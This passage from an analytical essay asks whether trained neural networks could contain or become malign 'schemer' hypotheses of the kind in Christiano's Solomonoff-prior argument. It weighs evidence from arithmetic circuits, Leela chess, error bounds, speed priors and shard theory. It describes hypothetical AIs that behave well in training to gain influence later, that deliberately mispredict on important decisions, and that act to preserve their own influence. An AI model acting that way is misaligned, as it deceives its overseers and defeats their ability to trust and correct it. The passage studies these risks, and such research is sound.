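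The third property needs more care, because a fragment can ruin an answer without being a predictor. In the invented example for 226 − 68, three rules each added 4 to the logits of the answers they favored, and 158 won with a logit of 12. A faulty rule that added 20 to the logit of 157 would raise it from 8 to 28, and the model would answer 157 almost every time. But the rule could not detect when a wrong answer would be advantageous. If it fired during training, training would weaken it. If it fired only on inputs that never occurred in training, it would have no obvious reason to develop unless someone planted it, whereas in Christiano's argument the agents' goals provide that reason.

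Parts that are nearly identical and average out one another's errors don't fit the argument either, for a different reason. Each may make a complete prediction, as in Peng and colleagues' model, but the predictions are too similar for evidence to favor one over the others. Each part also has a small, fixed share of the result, so if 16 layers all estimate a change of 10 and one switches to −10, the average falls only to 8.75. But if the function they all approximate is harmful, the average will be harmful too.

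The nearest match to this argument is in-context learning, where evidence in the prompt can change which memorized process a network uses for later predictions. But the known hypotheses there are small random processes that don't model a user or have any reason to deceive one.

The lack of separate hypotheses also removes a possible defense. In the example with two programs, a cautious user could put off the decision after seeing that the forecasts, 0.99 and 0.01, disagree. A network that combines fragments doesn't produce rival forecasts to compare.

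### How much can arithmetic show?

The evidence that models are collections of fragments comes mostly from narrow tasks and fairly small models, which are poor places to look for a schemer. An agent that wanted to influence important decisions would have no reason to get 226 − 68 wrong. On arithmetic it would behave just like an honest predictor, and it might well use the same neurons. If we find a bag of heuristics there, we learn how the model subtracts, but little about how it would answer a high-stakes question.

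The choice of task also affects what researchers find, as it did with look-ahead in chess. If goal-directed computation occurs mainly on difficult problems with long-term consequences, studies of single-token answers will miss it. This doesn't make a hidden schemer likely, but it means the results on arithmetic and Othello are only limited evidence against one.

### A single agent needs no mixture

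Fragments can also combine into one goal-directed computation. In Leela, an attention head that just carries information between two squares is part of a process that takes future moves into account. Similarly, thousands of simple components could together represent a goal, predict the effects of different answers and choose the answer that best serves the goal. Such a network could behave well in training because it predicted that this would help it later. This wouldn't require a rival inside the network, because the whole network would be the agent.

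The argument would then be about which network training produces. Xu notes that Christiano's claim about neural networks concerns their implicit prior, meaning the kinds of network that training tends to favor among those that fit the data. On this reading, the hypotheses are entire networks, and they have all three properties: each makes a complete forecast, training selects or rejects it as a whole, and two networks that agree on the training data may disagree later. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue for this reason that standard tests can't give enough assurance that a widely deployed, generally intelligent system is safe.

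Evidence about the parts of one network can't refute this version, but it could make this version less likely if it showed that training usually produces loose collections of rules and rarely connects them into an agent. The studies of arithmetic and board games partly support this, but the chess results are evidence against it for problems that require planning.

The two versions also carry different risks. Suppose 0.1% of the parameter settings that fit the training data produce a schemer. A Bayesian average would give schemers 0.1% of the weight on every question, which would rarely change an answer. If ordinary training instead picked one setting at random, there would be a 99.9% chance of no schemer and a 0.1% chance that the whole network was a schemer. Real training doesn't sample in this simple way, so the fraction of settings is only a rough guide to how likely each outcome is.

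### Bayesian learning over whole networks

How much of the original argument carries over depends on how closely training resembles Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg (2026) notes that researchers regularly use Solomonoff induction to try to explain modern deep learning. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) makes the strong claim that training a language model approximates the Solomonoff prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate Solomonoff induction. *Deep Learning is Cheap Solomonoff Induction* offers a looser sketch in which parameter settings play the role of programs, and admits that it involves "a lot of hand waving". Even if a network's predictions were similar to those of Solomonoff induction, the network could produce them without running any of the programs in the Solomonoff mixture.

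The Solomonoff predictor considers programs of every length and lets them run forever, whereas training adjusts the parameters of one fixed-size network. A 32-layer model passes each token through 32 layers before it outputs a prediction. It can't run the Game of Life long enough for intelligent beings to evolve, so the literal story of a civilization inside a program doesn't apply to a single prediction.

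A closer comparison is induction over programs with limited length, memory and running time. Bushnaq's bound applies to these programs as well as to a network's parameters. Under this bound, a mixture's error exceeds that of any member by at most the number of bits needed to specify that member. The bound doesn't require future inputs to resemble past ones, so it still holds if the questions change from ordinary to unusual.

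Whether a network's parameters behave like programs depends on its design. Bushnaq's definition is broad enough to include a family of polynomials, and he doubts that a uniform prior over polynomials acts much like a prior over programs. Transformers that write out their reasoning are better candidates because they can simulate a time-limited universal computer, but he found it harder than expected to prove that this ability is enough.

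Commenters on Wyeth's post disagree about whether such a bound would rule out a schemer. One argues that a time-limited version of Solomonoff induction behaves sensibly because its total error is bounded. Another replies that the search might find a program that is a good learner with its own goals, and that this program could wait indefinitely before making a false prediction.

The reply is right about what the bound permits. Suppose the best program is 1,000 bits long and always gives the truth a probability of 1. Each time the mixture gives the truth a probability of only one in a thousand, it loses about 10 bits. The bound therefore allows about 100 such errors, and they could all fall on important decisions. A long record of accurate predictions doesn't reduce that number. However, the bound doesn't imply that anything will make those errors on purpose.

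Limits on running time may not exclude agents either. Xu discusses a "speed prior", which penalizes slow programs, including those that simulate entire universes. He also reports an argument by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger that a fast program might still search for other programs to do its work and could find a malign one. A limit on computation rules out an evolving civilization far more clearly than it rules out a compact planner that training has already shaped.

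### Agents that a network predicts

A language model may also represent agents because inferring who is writing, and what that person wants, helps it continue a prompt such as a speech, an email or a chess commentary. The inferred author then affects every later word, so evidence in the prompt can shift influence from one complete character to another. Each character doesn't need its own circuit. In Gibson and colleagues' experiment, one set of components could follow any of the memorized processes, depending on the task vector.

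An example in the discussion of *Formal Inner Alignment Prospectus* shows why this could matter. Dr Nefarious wants to manipulate people through the models they use. Someone asks a model that knows about him to predict what he will do. A correct prediction lets Dr Nefarious influence that person, because he can choose his actions for the effect that predicting them will have, while a model that gives an incorrect one has failed as a predictor. The problem comes from answering a dangerous question accurately, so it would arise just as easily in a network made of fragments.

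This influence is narrower than that of a malign hypothesis in a mixture, because Dr Nefarious affects the answer only when a prompt makes him relevant, and he gains no weight on unrelated questions. But a prompt may not reveal which author the model is predicting. An honest adviser and a manipulator who begins with honest advice could write the same first ten pages. A model couldn't tell them apart using those pages alone, just as past data couldn't separate the honest program from the scheming one.

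A model might also adopt a malign hypothesis through reasoning. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, imagines an oracle that governs a world. The oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation built to influence oracles like itself, and then hands a border planet to hostile aliens. It doesn't need to run a mixture of programs, since a single reasoner can hold several complete theories as beliefs and shift its confidence between them.

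Vanessa Kosoy argues in a review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that this danger doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. In her view, it threatens any system, including a neural network, that prefers simple explanations, treats its own observations as the thing to explain, and can reason well enough about what other universes might contain. The system wouldn't have to simulate those universes in detail, because rough statistics about their inhabitants could be enough.

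A commenter replies that people rarely act on such abstract arguments when they conflict with something concrete, and that it is hard to imagine being more than 95% confident in a theory of this kind. Kosoy answers that the theory only seems weak because nobody has worked it out, and that a good reasoner would have to take it seriously if it explained the exact values of physical constants that nothing else could explain. No known theory does this, so the dispute is about what a much more capable reasoner would find, and studies of how current models add numbers can't settle it.

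### Shards and heuristics

Some researchers expect trained minds to remain collections of context-bound parts even when they are very capable. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed, applies this idea to values. A shard is a piece of computation that influences decisions in certain contexts because similar decisions led to reward in the past. A child who has often enjoyed juice might develop a shard that steers them towards juice when some is nearby but has little effect in a classroom. On this view, training produces many such influences rather than one goal that governs every decision.

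If shard theory is right about AI systems, a schemer of the original kind is less likely, because no single goal would control behavior in every context. But shards are larger than the heuristics in arithmetic circuits and more like rival hypotheses, since two shards can favor incompatible actions and reward can strengthen a shard as a unit. As in a mixture of experts, the situation largely determines which shards are active.

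Critics doubt that an agent would stay divided in this way, because conflicting shards waste effort and a capable agent has a reason to resolve the conflicts and pursue something more consistent. A shard that can plan might also steer the agent away from experiences that would weaken the shard. This would revive part of Christiano's worry, since one component would be acting to preserve its own influence. Shard theory doesn't rule this out, and how far shards would merge or compete in a very capable system is an open question.

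The heuristics hypothesis is about computation rather than values. It proposes that everything a neural network does can be usefully described as simple, local functions learned from data, some of which use the outputs of others, and that networks generalize by combining these functions in new ways. The hypothesis allows for planning and search if these are also built from heuristics. It also suggests that systems will become very good at some tasks while remaining poor at others, and that sudden jumps in general ability are less likely. The arithmetic neurons are among its best evidence, since exact calculation looks like a task for which a network would learn a general algorithm.

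The main weakness of the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis, which its proponent acknowledges, is that enough heuristics can reproduce any function. A schemer could be made of heuristics just as a calculator can, so the hypothesis doesn't by itself exclude any behavior. Its testable claim is that people will be able to understand the heuristics and how they fit together. The evidence for this may be biased, because researchers find simple rules more easily than computations spread over thousands of neurons. Many of OthelloGPT's neurons also fit no simple rule.

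Critics can accept that today's models subtract with heuristics and still expect larger models to learn general algorithms, including general methods of pursuing goals. Supporters agree that this may happen eventually, but argue that models could transform the world while still relying mainly on heuristics.
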